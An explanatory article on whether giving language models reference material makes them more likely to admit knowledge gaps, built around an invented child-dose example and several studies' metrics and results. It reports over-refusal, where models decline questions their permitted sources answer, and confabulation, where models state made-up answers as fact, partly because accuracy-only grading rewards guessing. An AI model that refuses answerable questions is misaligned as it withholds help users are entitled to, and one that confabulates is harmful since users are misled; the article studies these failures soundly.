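# Does giving a language model reference material make it more likely to admit what it does not know?

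## What a knowledge gap is for a model with and without reference material

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer a question from its training alone or with the help of text supplied with the question, such as search results, a manual or a clinical guideline. This text is called reference material. A model that has it is grounded, and the same model without it is unaided. Either one has a knowledge gap when its sources cannot answer the question, and the user depends on the response to make that gap clear. Researchers disagree about whether reference material makes a model more or less likely to admit a gap.

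This section uses one invented example throughout, and the medicine and all the figures in it are fictitious. A parent has the printed leaflet for a painkiller, which lists the adult dose, one 400 mg tablet up to three times a day, but doesn't mention children. The parent asks an assistant how much to give a six-year-old. The correct answer, 100 mg up to three times a day, is in a handbook for children's doctors but not in the leaflet.

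### How an unaided model answers

Developers train a model on a very large body of text by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. After training, the model retains only the weights, and whatever it can reproduce from them is its parametric knowledge. To answer the parent's question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the response, and this repeats until the response is complete.

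The model produces its answer word by word without looking anything up. If the training text contained the children's dose many times, "100 mg" is a likely output. If it did not, the model still produces a next word, which may be a figure in milligrams because such figures often follow questions about doses. The same process produces both recalled and invented doses, and the two can look the same to a reader.

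A model produces "I don't know", like any other text, only where training has made it more likely than other continuations. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *ERA* that standard training methods reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. An exam with no penalty for wrong answers encourages guessing in the same way, because a guess sometimes earns a mark that a blank never would.

To define what a model "knows", Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, ask it each question several times without any passages, using a different random seed each time. They count the answer as known if the share of correct responses exceeds a chosen threshold. Knowledge in this sense is a matter of degree, since a model may answer the same question correctly seven times in ten. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt could change which answers count as known.

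### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The parent can paste the whole text of one short leaflet into the question. A pharmacy with thousands of leaflets cannot do this, so it would use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses a wiki about the video game Minecraft, with 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The software splits the pages into 11,612 passages of at most 1,500 characters and puts the page title at the start of each. Neighbouring passages have some overlap so that sentences near a cut keep their context. The software then builds two indexes. One records which words occur in which passage. For the other, a separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers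 that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

When a question arrives, the software searches both indexes and takes the 20 best passages from each. It merges the two rankings by giving a passage 1/(60 + *r*) points for rank *r* in each list and adding the points. This strongly favors passages that both searches find. A passage that ranks first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, about twice the score of a passage that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other. The software puts the five highest-scoring passages into the model's input, along with the instructions and the question. The model then generates its response one fragment at a time, as it would without the passages, but the passages now influence the probability of each fragment.

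The search ranks whatever is in the collection, so it returns five passages even when none of them is useful. A search for the children's dose would probably return the passage on the adult dose, because nothing else in the collection is as similar to the question. The passages also don't change the model's weights, so the model can still produce anything it could produce from memory, and only an instruction or further training discourages it from doing so.

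Reference material can fail to cover a question because the collection lacks the answer, or because the search missed the passage that had it. In both cases the model receives passages without the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines coverage by the text that reaches the model. A question has sufficient context if and only if it has a plausible answer given the information in that text. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory on the point is insufficient. The answer may combine facts from the text but may not rely on connections the text lacks. For example, a leaflet that lists a children's dose of 5 mg per kilogram of body weight would be sufficient for a parent who asks what dose to give a 20 kg child.

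Under this definition, text can be sufficient even if it is wrong. If a misprint gave the adult dose as 40 mg, the leaflet would still be sufficient for a question about that dose, and a faithful answer would be wrong. Sun and colleagues use a stricter test, in which passages cover a question only if they contain or directly imply the correct answer, so the misprinted leaflet would not count. Researchers can apply this test because they have an answer key, which an assistant in ordinary use lacks.

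### Four cases and two rules

The model may or may not know the answer, and the material may or may not cover it, which makes four cases. In each case, a good response depends on which sources the model is allowed to use. A material-only rule restricts it to the supplied text, while a combined rule also lets it use its parametric knowledge. The table applies both rules to the leaflet.

| Question | Does the model know the answer? | Good response under the material-only rule | Good response under the combined rule |
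|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dose (in the leaflet) | Yes | 400 mg, from the leaflet | 400 mg |
| Adult dose (in the leaflet) | No | 400 mg, from the leaflet | 400 mg, from the leaflet |
| Child's dose (not in the leaflet) | Yes | Tell the parent that the leaflet has no child's dose, and give none | 100 mg, ideally with a note that the figure is not from the leaflet |
| Child's dose (not in the leaflet) | No | Tell the parent that the leaflet has no child's dose, and give none | Tell the parent that the answer is missing, and give none |

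The rules differ in only one row, where the child's dose is part of the model's knowledge but missing from the leaflet. The response "100 mg up to three times a day" is true, so it counts as a success under the combined rule. Under the material-only rule it is a failure, specifically a grounding violation, because the text the system was meant to rely on does not support it. Leaving out the dose is correct under the material-only rule but needlessly unhelpful under the combined rule.

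The argument for the material-only rule is that someone can check the result. A pharmacist can compare the response with the leaflet, but nobody can inspect where a remembered figure came from or how old it is. Sun and colleagues object that the rule excludes every question the model could have answered correctly without the passages. Like Shin and colleagues, they count a question as answerable if the model can answer it from memory or the passages cover it, and as a knowledge gap only if neither is true.

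This union leaves out some answers that require combining the two sources. Suppose the leaflet said that the children's dose was the same as for another painkiller it named, and the model had learned the children's dose of that painkiller. Neither source alone would contain the answer, but the model could work it out from both. Joren and colleagues allow for this, since their ideal model answers whenever the text combined with its parametric knowledge is enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information.

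Reference material can therefore create a knowledge gap as well as close one. A model that knows the child's dose has no gap when it works unaided, but it should decline the same question when it has the leaflet and the material-only rule. If a model declines more often once it has documents, it may have become better at recognising missing information, or it may just be following a stricter rule that came with the documents.

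Instructions used in practice do not always make clear which rule applies. Thakur and colleagues intend a combined rule, but their prompt tells the model to refuse if the context "or your own knowledge" lacks the answer. Read literally, this means the model must refuse whenever either source lacks the answer. The refusal sentence they prescribe mentions only the context.

A model that does not know the child's dose may still guess the correct 100 mg. Sun and colleagues treat that response as one to discourage in training, even though it is true, because rewarding it would encourage speculation. Shin and colleagues do the same and speak of "lucky guesses". The parent would get the right dose this time but could not tell this response from a wrong one.

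### What the parent might read

The parent's question can draw several kinds of response, and the differences between them are easy to lose in a single score.

A model abstains when it withholds a direct answer, as in "The leaflet lists a dose for adults only, so I can't give you one for a child. A pharmacist can tell you." This response also contains a gap disclosure, because it tells the parent that the needed information is missing. Abstention and disclosure usually occur together, and most studies use abstention to measure disclosure, but one can occur without the other. For example, a model that says "I can't help with medical questions" abstains without telling the parent anything about the leaflet.

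A model can also disclose the gap and still give an answer: "The leaflet has no dose for children. From general knowledge, and not from the leaflet, the usual dose at six is 100 mg up to three times a day. Please confirm it with a pharmacist." If the model knows the dose, this is about as good as a response can be under the combined rule. Under the material-only rule, it breaks the restriction, though openly. Some scoring schemes count it simply as an answer, an issue covered in the section on measurement. The parent can see from the disclosure where the figure comes from, but the disclosure doesn't make the figure more accurate, and a model that does not know the dose could attach the same disclosure to a wrong figure, such as 200 mg.

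A confabulation is a made-up answer stated as fact, such as "Give half a tablet, 200 mg, up to three times a day." Many papers call this hallucination, but Thakur and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the older clinical word for filling a gap in knowledge with plausible invention. The dose in this example is twice the correct one, but it looks as if it was worked out from the leaflet because it is exactly half of a figure the parent can see there.

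A premise denial rejects the question instead of admitting ignorance, such as "There is no children's dose of this medicine." It sounds cautious, but a parent who believes it may stop looking, and the lack of a children's dose in the leaflet is not evidence that none exists. Thakur and colleagues point out that documents go out of date, so something missing from every source the model has may well exist by the time somebody asks about it. The same is true of something missing from the training text. They class such a denial as unsupported even when it happens to be true. The model could instead say "the leaflet mentions no children's dose", which is accurate, or "I can't tell whether one exists", which is an honest abstention. If the leaflet warned against use under the age of twelve, repeating that warning would be a supported answer, not a denial.

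Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model refuses even though the permitted sources would have produced a correct answer. If the parent asks for the adult dose and the model wrongly replies that the leaflet does not contain it, that is over-refusal under both rules. If the model knows the child's dose but withholds it, that is over-refusal only under the combined rule. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) addresses the problem by estimating how uncertain the model is without any passages, as a sign of whether its own knowledge is enough to answer, before deciding whether it should refuse.

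### Two opposed expectations

As the leaflet example suggests, reference material should arguably make a model more likely to disclose a gap. Without the leaflet, the model cannot look up what its weights contain, and nothing in its input shows that the child's dose is missing, so it has to judge its own memory. With the leaflet, it only has to read the page and notice that the page gives a dose for adults but none for children. According to Joren and colleagues, RAG aims to use the supplied text to turn wrong answers into correct ones, or into abstentions where the text falls short.

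The same leaflet could also make a model less likely to admit what it does not know. It is about the right medicine and provides a unit, a schedule and a number to halve, all of which an unaided model would have had to invent. Joren and colleagues observed a fall in abstention and suggest, as a possible explanation, that the presence of any contextual information may raise a model's confidence. Training could add to the effect. Sun and colleagues describe a common practice in which developers fine-tune models on a mixture of useful and useless passages, always with an answer as the target. This could teach a model to treat any page of text as a cue to answer.

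Both effects can act on the same question, so the leaflet cannot show which is stronger. How much documents change a model's behavior also depends on how often it declines to answer without them, since a rate near zero can hardly fall and one near 100% can hardly rise. A fair test has to ask the same model the same questions with and without the material, and make clear whether the model was free to answer from memory.

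## How gap disclosure is measured

To measure gap disclosure, researchers need questions that the reference material does not answer. They obtain these questions in several ways, and what they can infer from a refusal depends on the method.

### Questions that the material does not answer

Some researchers ask about facts newer than the document collection. DeclineCraft has 300 such questions, along with 700 that its wiki pages can answer. Thakur and colleagues took the newer facts from 170 wiki pages created after the collection's cut-off date. A language model wrote a short scene from the older pages, such as a player on a horse approaching a fence, and then added a question about something newer, such as the protection that copper horse armor gives. Because the scene comes from the older pages, the search tends to return passages that match the scene but lack the fact needed to answer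 the question. For 71.3% of the 300 questions, the five retrieved passages included at least one that the model had used to write the question.

Under the combined rule, a model should admit a gap only when the answer is in neither its training nor the documents. A fact newer than both can create such a gap. Thakur and colleagues therefore looked up the models' published training cut-off dates. They also asked the models the 300 questions without any documents, since a model that often answers correctly may have been trained on the later pages. They discarded questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that the answer was in neither source. Such a set becomes outdated as developers train models on later text, but the same procedure can produce another set from a later date.

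A researcher can also remove documents from a collection, or look for questions that the collection never covered. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), an audit of commercial assistants, collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and kept as "canaries" the 18 questions whose documents turned out not to state the answer. A system that declines a canary is following the material-only rule. It may well be able to answer from its training, because the questions are about public facts that often appear in training text, so the canaries test whether it keeps to the documents more than whether it recognizes gaps in its own knowledge. The set is also very small. Each system was given every canary three times, for 54 trials, but repeating a question gives less information than asking a new one.

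Joren and colleagues instead sorted existing pairs of questions and passages, using a language model to rate whether each passage was sufficient to answer its question. The best rater matched the human label on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult pairs. This method can label thousands of pairs cheaply, and the passages have the gaps that real searches leave. However, each rating mistake puts a question in the wrong group, so a model that correctly reads an answer from the passage may appear to have guessed it.

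Other tests edit a passage that contained the answer. For example, a researcher could take a leaflet that lists a child's dose and delete only that line. The subject, length and style hardly change, so a change in the model's response is probably due to the missing line. RefusalBench, a benchmark that Thakur and colleagues mention, alters pairs of questions and passages in this way to see when models decline. Editing tests how carefully a model reads the passage, but it cannot remove the fact from the model's weights. A researcher who wants a refusal therefore also has to impose the material-only rule.

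Finally, there are questions that nobody can answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 questions, half of them answerable, for *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Some of the unanswerable ones are about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out essential information, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The researchers paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, so that a model could not tell them apart by general appearance.

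These questions test whether a model recognises a problem with the question itself. For example, no leaflet or search result can supply the winner of a match that hasn't been played. The parent's question about the child's dose does have an answer, but it is somewhere else. A model could be good at noticing one problem and poor at noticing the other, so a result on impossible questions may not apply to cases where a document is missing.

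### Rates and their denominators

Thakur and colleagues use three measures:

- Correct abstention rate = unanswerable questions on which the model admits that it lacks the answer ÷ all unanswerable questions
- Attempt rate = answerable questions that the model tries to answer ÷ all answerable questions
- Answer accuracy = total score on answerable questions ÷ number of answerable questions

For accuracy, a correct answer scores 1, a partly correct answer scores 0.5, and a wrong answer or refusal scores 0. A model that declined every question would have a perfect correct abstention rate but score zero on the other two measures, so none of the three is very informative alone.

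A low attempt rate usually indicates over-refusal. In DeclineCraft, however, the search gave the model the right passage for only 91.0% of the answerable questions. On some of the others, declining was a sensible response to the text the model had, but the score still counts it against the model.

A simpler measure is the share of all questions, answerable or not, on which a model abstains. This measure can be badly misleading when comparing a grounded model with an unaided one. In an invented example, an unaided model knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, abstains on 42 and makes up answers to the other 28. Retrieval then supplies the answers to 50 of the 70 questions it could not answer. The grounded model abstains on 14 of the remaining 20 and makes up answers to 6. Abstention falls from 42% to 14% of all questions, although the share of gaps the model admits rises from 60% to 70%.

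| | Unaided model | Grounded model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 30 | 80 |
| Knowledge gaps | 70 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 42 | 14 |
| Made-up answers | 28 | 6 |
| Abstentions as a share of all questions | 42% | 14% |
| Abstentions as a share of knowledge gaps | 60% | 70% |

With retrieval, the model abstains two thirds less often overall because it has fewer gaps to admit. It admits a larger share of its remaining gaps than it did without retrieval.

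The rise from 60% to 70% doesn't show whether retrieval increased disclosure either, because the first figure covers all 70 questions and the second covers only the 20 that retrieval failed to cover. Those 20 may be the most obscure, and an unaided model may more easily recognise its ignorance of obscure subjects. If the unaided model abstained on 16 of the 20, retrieval lowered disclosure on them from 80% to 70%. If it abstained on 8, retrieval raised disclosure from 40% to 70%. Both possibilities fit the table, since the rest of the unaided model's 42 abstentions could have been on the other 50 questions.

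A fair comparison therefore uses the same questions with and without the reference material, and these must be questions the material does not cover. DeclineCraft and the over-searching study both do this, but they use different kinds of questions and get opposite results, which a later section describes.

### A score that charges for wrong answers

Separate rates show what a model does, but they don't say how many refusals are worth one avoided error. Do Rosario and colleagues combine the outcomes into a single score:

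*Q* = Pr(correct) − *k* Pr(wrong)

Pr(correct) and Pr(wrong) are the shares of all questions that a system answers correctly and incorrectly. Abstentions score zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is *k*, which is 4 in the audit.

Suppose one system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, while another answers 80 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and declines the other 18. The first system has higher accuracy, 90% to 80%. But if the score is accuracy minus *k* times the error rate, with *k* = 4, the first system scores 0.90 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.80 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.72.

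The penalty also determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, an answer earns one point with probability *p* and loses *k* points with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), and an abstention scores zero. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) ≥ 0

*p*(1 + *k*) ≥ *k*

*p* ≥ *k*/(*k* + 1)

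With *k* = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. At 70% confidence, the expected score for answering is −0.5 points (0.7 − 4 × 0.3), and at 90% confidence it is +0.5. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. With *k* = 0, *Q* is accuracy and the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making.

The right *k* depends on how much harm an error would do, so it cannot be calculated. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A penalty of 4 would permit an answer about the child's dose that had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, which few parents would accept. A threshold of 99% would require *k* = 99.

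Because do Rosario and colleagues did not tell the systems about the penalty, the audit's *Q* values measure how cautious each product is by default, not whether it would adjust to higher stakes. The researchers also deduct 4 points whenever a grounded system answers a canary, even correctly, but exempt the unaided model because it has no documents to follow. A correct answer to a canary therefore earns the unaided model 1 point and loses a grounded system 4. With 18 canaries in 1,000 questions, this can change the difference between their *Q* values by at most 0.09.

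### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models grade answers only as right or wrong, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an admission of not knowing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep making things up.

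Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A admits when it is unsure, and Model B always guesses. Model B scores higher because some of its guesses are correct and the wrong ones score no worse than Model A's admissions. A developer who chooses between training methods by test scores will tend to choose the one that produces Model B. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission could still score below a fair answer that contained made-up material.

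In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested part of this argument on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, they had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so whether the safeguard appeared to help or harm depended only on the scoring method. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%, but with a one-point penalty for errors, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

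They propose that test questions should state how they are scored, for example that a wrong answer loses three points or, equivalently, that "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They concede that people rarely attach a scoring rule to an ordinary question, so models may behave differently in everyday use.

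The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy can penalize a cautious method. It does not measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers pursuing accuracy, which would require examining how companies train and select models. According to the 2025 paper, retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. This incentive helps explain why models admit so few gaps in general, but it does not predict whether a leaflet will make them admit more or fewer.

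### Who decides that a response is an admission

All of these measures require each response to be labelled, and a large test can produce tens of thousands of responses. Searching for phrases such as "I don't know" would miss admissions such as "the leaflet covers adults only" and wrongly count confident answers such as "I don't know why people find this confusing, the dose is 200 mg". Researchers therefore use another language model as the judge, giving it the question, the response, a set of criteria and, if the question has one, a correct answer.

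Studies differ in how they sort and grade responses. In DeclineCraft, one judge sorts responses into abstentions, premise denials and attempted answers, and three others grade the attempts. In the commercial audit, a small model separates attempts from abstentions, and three models from different companies grade the attempts by majority vote. The sorting step is easy to overlook, but errors in it can ruin a study. In trial runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their sorting model was failing without warning, and that the backup rule would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer.

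Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with people's. Three annotators labelled 70 DeclineCraft responses, and the judge matched the majority on 96% of them. Most disagreements were over responses that began with an admission and then denied that the item existed. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 88% to 98%. Grading answers for correctness was harder. On 30 attempted answers, agreement between judges and people was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but the people agreed with one another less, at 0.42.

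Xie and colleagues report that their judge's decisions matched human annotations 84% of the time. Three different judges agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention decisions. This agreement is good evidence that the judgments are consistent but weaker evidence that they are correct, because language models can misread a response in the same way.

The effect of a 16% error rate depends on which responses the judge mislabels. If the judge mislabels a random 16% of abstentions and a random 16% of other responses in both arms, a true abstention rate *a* appears as 0.84*a* + 0.16(1 − *a*), or 0.16 + 0.68*a*. True rates of 60% and 70% would then appear as 56.8% and 63.6%, so the ten-point difference would shrink to 6.8 points but keep its direction.

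Judging errors are worse when they affect one arm more than the other, because they can reverse the comparison. Grounded responses often summarise what the documents contain before admitting what is missing, and a judge could mistake the summary for an answer. If the judge overlooked 16% of the admissions in the grounded arm and none in the unaided arm, a true rate of 70% would appear as 58.8%. The grounded model would then seem to disclose fewer gaps than an unaided model with a true rate of 60%, when it disclosed more. An overall agreement figure cannot rule this out, so a study should ideally report agreement separately for responses with and without documents.

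### Premise denials and hedged answers

The studies do not share a definition of abstention, which even a judge that made no mistakes would need. DeclineCraft does not count denying a question's premise as abstention, whether or not the model then guesses an answer. Thakur and colleagues also repeated their analysis under a lenient rule that does count it. Their findings about retrieval held, but their findings about release dates and "thinking" (a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers) changed.

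For example, suppose a model is asked 100 unanswerable questions. With thinking off, it admits it doesn't know 40 times, denies the premise 10 times and makes up 50 answers. With thinking on, it admits it doesn't know 30 times, denies the premise 20 times and again makes up 50 answers. Abstention falls from 40% to 30% under the strict rule but stays at 50% under the lenient rule.

For some questions, though, denial is the right response. A model asked how many eggs tigers lay should reply that tigers do not lay eggs, not that it lacks information. A test of false premises therefore has to give credit for the kind of sentence that DeclineCraft counts as a failure. Whether a denial is right depends on whether the model has grounds for it, which a judge cannot determine from the form of the response alone.

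Hedged answers cause a similar problem, as with the response that told the parent about the gap in the leaflet but offered 100 mg anyway. If neither the documents nor the model's training supported that figure, DeclineCraft would not count the response as a correct abstention, because it includes an unsupported answer. The commercial audit treats any attempt to answer a canary as a violation, even if the response is open about the answer's source. Xie and colleagues define abstention more broadly, as deliberately withholding a direct answer, and include responses that express "essential caveats" or give only partial information. Under their definition, the classification depends largely on whether the judge thinks the model has committed itself to the 100 mg.

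Whether a study measures abstention or disclosure can reverse its result. Suppose an unaided model faces 20 unanswerable questions, declines 12 and makes up answers to 8. With documents, it declines 8, makes up answers to 4, and on the other 8 says that the documents lack the answer but gives one anyway. Abstention falls from 60% to 40%, while the share of responses that disclose the gap rises from 60% to 80%. Users would learn about missing information more often but would also receive more unsupported answers. Only a study that labels disclosure and answering separately could report both changes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that dividing responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple, and that tests should ideally handle phrases such as "I would guess".

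### The same permission in both arms

Differences in prompt instructions can also affect how often a model declines to answer. A typical prompt for a grounded model includes a line such as "If the passages do not contain the answer, say that you don't know." An unaided model often receives only the question. If the grounded model declines more often, the cause may be the documents or the added line.

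Instructions alone can change how often a model abstains. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, which used no documents, models abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose. But permission to abstain doesn't guarantee that a model will. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked a model for one author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

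To separate the effect of the documents from the effect of permission to say "I don't know", a researcher has to give the unaided model equivalent permission. Suppose that on a set of unanswerable questions, an unaided model admits 20% of its gaps with a bare prompt and 55% with permission, while the grounded model, with the same permission, admits 60%. Comparing the bare prompt with the grounded one would attribute a 40-point gain to the documents, although 35 of those points came from the permission.

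An unaided model has no passages to consult, so it can't be given exactly the same instruction as a model with reference material. Do Rosario and colleagues adapted the wording for their unaided model. After the main run, they found that one of the three commercial systems, made by their employer, CustomGPT.ai, had never received the instruction to decline, so its abstention rate is not directly comparable with the others.

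Even with equivalent wording, the comparison is unfair if the grounded model must answer only from the material, because that rule alone makes it decline questions it could answer unaided. Questions that neither the material nor the model's own knowledge can answer avoid this problem, since both models should decline them.

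## The same model with and without retrieval on ordinary factual questions

Most comparisons of models with and without retrieval use ordinary factual questions, on which a model may abstain less simply because the search found more answers. Retrieval cut abstention by more than half in some studies and raised it more than tenfold in others.

### Less abstention with documents

Joren and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval on three datasets. FreshQA supplied 452 questions whose answers can change over time, with links to web pages that should support the answers. Musique supplied 500 questions that require linking two to four facts, with 20 text snippets for each. HotpotQA supplied another 500 questions, some of which also require several facts, and five snippets for each came from a search.

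The rater described earlier, Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example, then sorted the questions by whether their text was sufficient. It agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for a simple check of whether the text contained the correct answer. To be sufficient, the text must also settle any ambiguity. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The rater judged the text sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, 44.6% in Musique and about 44% in HotpotQA.

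Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. All three models date from May to August 2024, so these figures come from systems several generations old.

These figures are weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that context raises a model's confidence. The researchers do not name the dataset behind the figures, which probably come from more than one. Claude's unaided rate of 84.1% can't come from a set of 500 questions, and GPT-4o's 34.4% can't come from a set of 452, so the two rates can't share a dataset unless the researchers pooled questions or dropped some. According to a caption, Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA. Claude's 52% abstention rate with retrieval does not seem to fit FreshQA, Musique or HotpotQA. It would leave at most 48% of questions answered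 correctly, but the paper's appendix implies that Claude with retrieval got about 64%, 55% and 51% right on those datasets, respectively. The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt, which may explain the mismatch.

Also, only the results with retrieval are split by whether the text was sufficient to answer the question, so a reader cannot tell how much of the drop in abstention came from questions where the text lacked the answer. Only that part of the drop would be a problem. Much of the drop was certainly warranted, since on FreshQA Gemini went from declining every question without retrieval to answering about 78% correctly with it.

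Gemini's 100% abstention rate is suspicious because a model that declines all 452 questions is not distinguishing between what it knows and what it doesn't. The researchers suggest that it may be cautious because the answers in FreshQA change, but the set-up could also explain the result. The printed prompts for the large models include an instruction to answer "using only the provided search results", and the paper does not include the prompt used without retrieval. If that prompt kept a similar restriction, Gemini may have declined because it had no search results to use. The researchers also counted empty responses as abstentions, so a formatting failure could have looked like a refusal. Neither possibility is confirmed, but either could produce a 100% rate even if Gemini never judged whether it knew the answers.

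The same printed prompts do not mention the option of saying "I don't know", and one version tells the model to give only the answer. This may have made the model abstain less often with retrieval.

The comparison is fairer for two smaller models in the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, because they were allowed to say "I don't know" both with and without documents. The table shows their results without retrieval, then with it.

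| Model and dataset | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Musique | 2.8% → 19.6% | 76.4% → 53.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 57.0% → 40.4% | 24.2% → 22.8% |
| Mistral, Musique | 6.6% → 28.8% | 29.8% → 11.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.2% | 60.4% → 44.2% |

Abstention fell in three of the four cases, and wrong answers fell in all but Llama on Musique. The fall in wrong answers does not fit well with the claim in a slide presentation by Joren and colleagues that models hallucinate more with retrieval. For Llama on Musique, abstentions fell by 22.8 points, while correct answers rose by 16.8 points and wrong answers by 6.

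Some results still suggest that the models are more confident with documents. Among the questions that Llama failed to answer correctly on Musique, it abstained on 79% without documents and 67% with them. The share also fell for Llama on HotpotQA (70% to 64%) and Mistral on Musique (32% to 17%), but rose for Mistral on HotpotQA (11% to 17%). Because of the denominator problem described earlier, the shares with and without documents cover different questions, so they can't establish whether documents made the models more confident.

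Models abstain more often when the text does not contain the answer. On the 115 cases that people had labelled, five models abstained on 2–11% of questions with sufficient text and 50–73% of questions without it. GPT-4o went from 4.8% to 61.5%. The models still gave wrong answers on 15–40% of the questions with insufficient text, so they often failed to notice that information was missing.

A model should not always abstain when the text is insufficient. Across the three main datasets, the large models answered roughly 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the text supplied one of the facts needed and the model knew the rest. The researchers believe the models already knew most of the answers, but some correct answers remained after the researchers excluded questions the models could answer without the text.

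A model should therefore abstain on fewer questions than the number with insufficient text. In Musique, 55.4% of questions had insufficient text, but Gemini answered 49.5% of those correctly, so it had neither sufficient text nor a correct answer on only 28% of all questions. The researchers count these correct answers as successes, although the prompt told the models to use only the search results. Under a strict rule that answers must come from the supplied material, many of them would be violations.

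### What kind of text makes a model confident

*Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of whether documents raise a model's confidence. The researchers asked models including ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether they could answer a question or would give up, and separately had them answer it anyway. The researchers could then compare each model's stated ability to answer with its actual performance. When the prompts included documents, they let the models use both the text and their own knowledge.

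On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, ordinary search results lowered ChatGPT's give-up rate from 57.4% to 26.6% and raised its accuracy from 33.4% to 39.4%. GPT-4's give-up rate fell from 15.2% to 12.6%. LLaMA 2's rose from 6.6% to 24.8%, even though its accuracy doubled.

ChatGPT's give-up rate fell much more than its accuracy rose, which suggests that some of its added confidence was unjustified. In a further test, Ren and colleagues had ChatGPT write documents about each question from memory, then gave it those documents as reference material. The documents could contain only what ChatGPT had already learned, and its accuracy hardly changed, at 32.2%, but its give-up rate fell to 7.4%. This is the best evidence here that text on the right subject can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

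Retrieval did, however, make the models more realistic when the researchers asked them to judge their answers afterwards. Without documents, GPT-4 judged 90.2% of its answers correct, but only 34.6% exactly matched the answer key. With search results, it judged 66.4% correct and 43.6% matched. Exact matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently, so both gaps probably overstate the model's overconfidence, but the gap shrank by more than half. Retrieval can therefore make a model more likely to attempt an answer and also less likely to judge that answer correct.

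The researchers then varied the documents, giving each model ten per question. Some sets contained the correct answer. Others lacked it, and their documents were closely related to the question, weakly related or chosen at random. The table shows how often each model said it could not answer. It leaves out Mistral, for which the paper reports two different rates without documents.

| Documents supplied | Davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2 |
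|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 57.4% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| With the answer | 15.8% | 22.6% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Closely related, no answer | 18.0% | 42.0% | 39.2% | 30.6% |
| Weakly related, no answer | 41.4% | 60.2% | 61.2% | 50.2% |
| Random, no answer | 88.4% | 91.0% | 71.4% | 93.4% |

Random documents made every model give up far more often, so not all added text raises confidence. Closely related documents without the answer had mixed effects. GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 gave up more often than without documents, as expected if they detected that the answer was missing. Davinci-003 and ChatGPT gave up less often, and their accuracy fell by more than half. The share of all questions that ChatGPT claimed it could answer but then got wrong rose from 24% to 48%.

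Some models therefore treated a closely related page as a reason to answer, which is the danger in the leaflet example. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, which summarizes the sufficient-context work, argues that relevance alone is the wrong thing to measure. The 2023 results support this, since the models' confidence rose and fell with relevance even when none of the documents contained the answer.

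Random documents caused the opposite error, making GPT-4 underconfident. Its accuracy barely changed, at 34.4% with them and 34.6% without, but the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 15.2% to 71.4%. When the researchers required an answer, it got about a quarter of the declined questions right.

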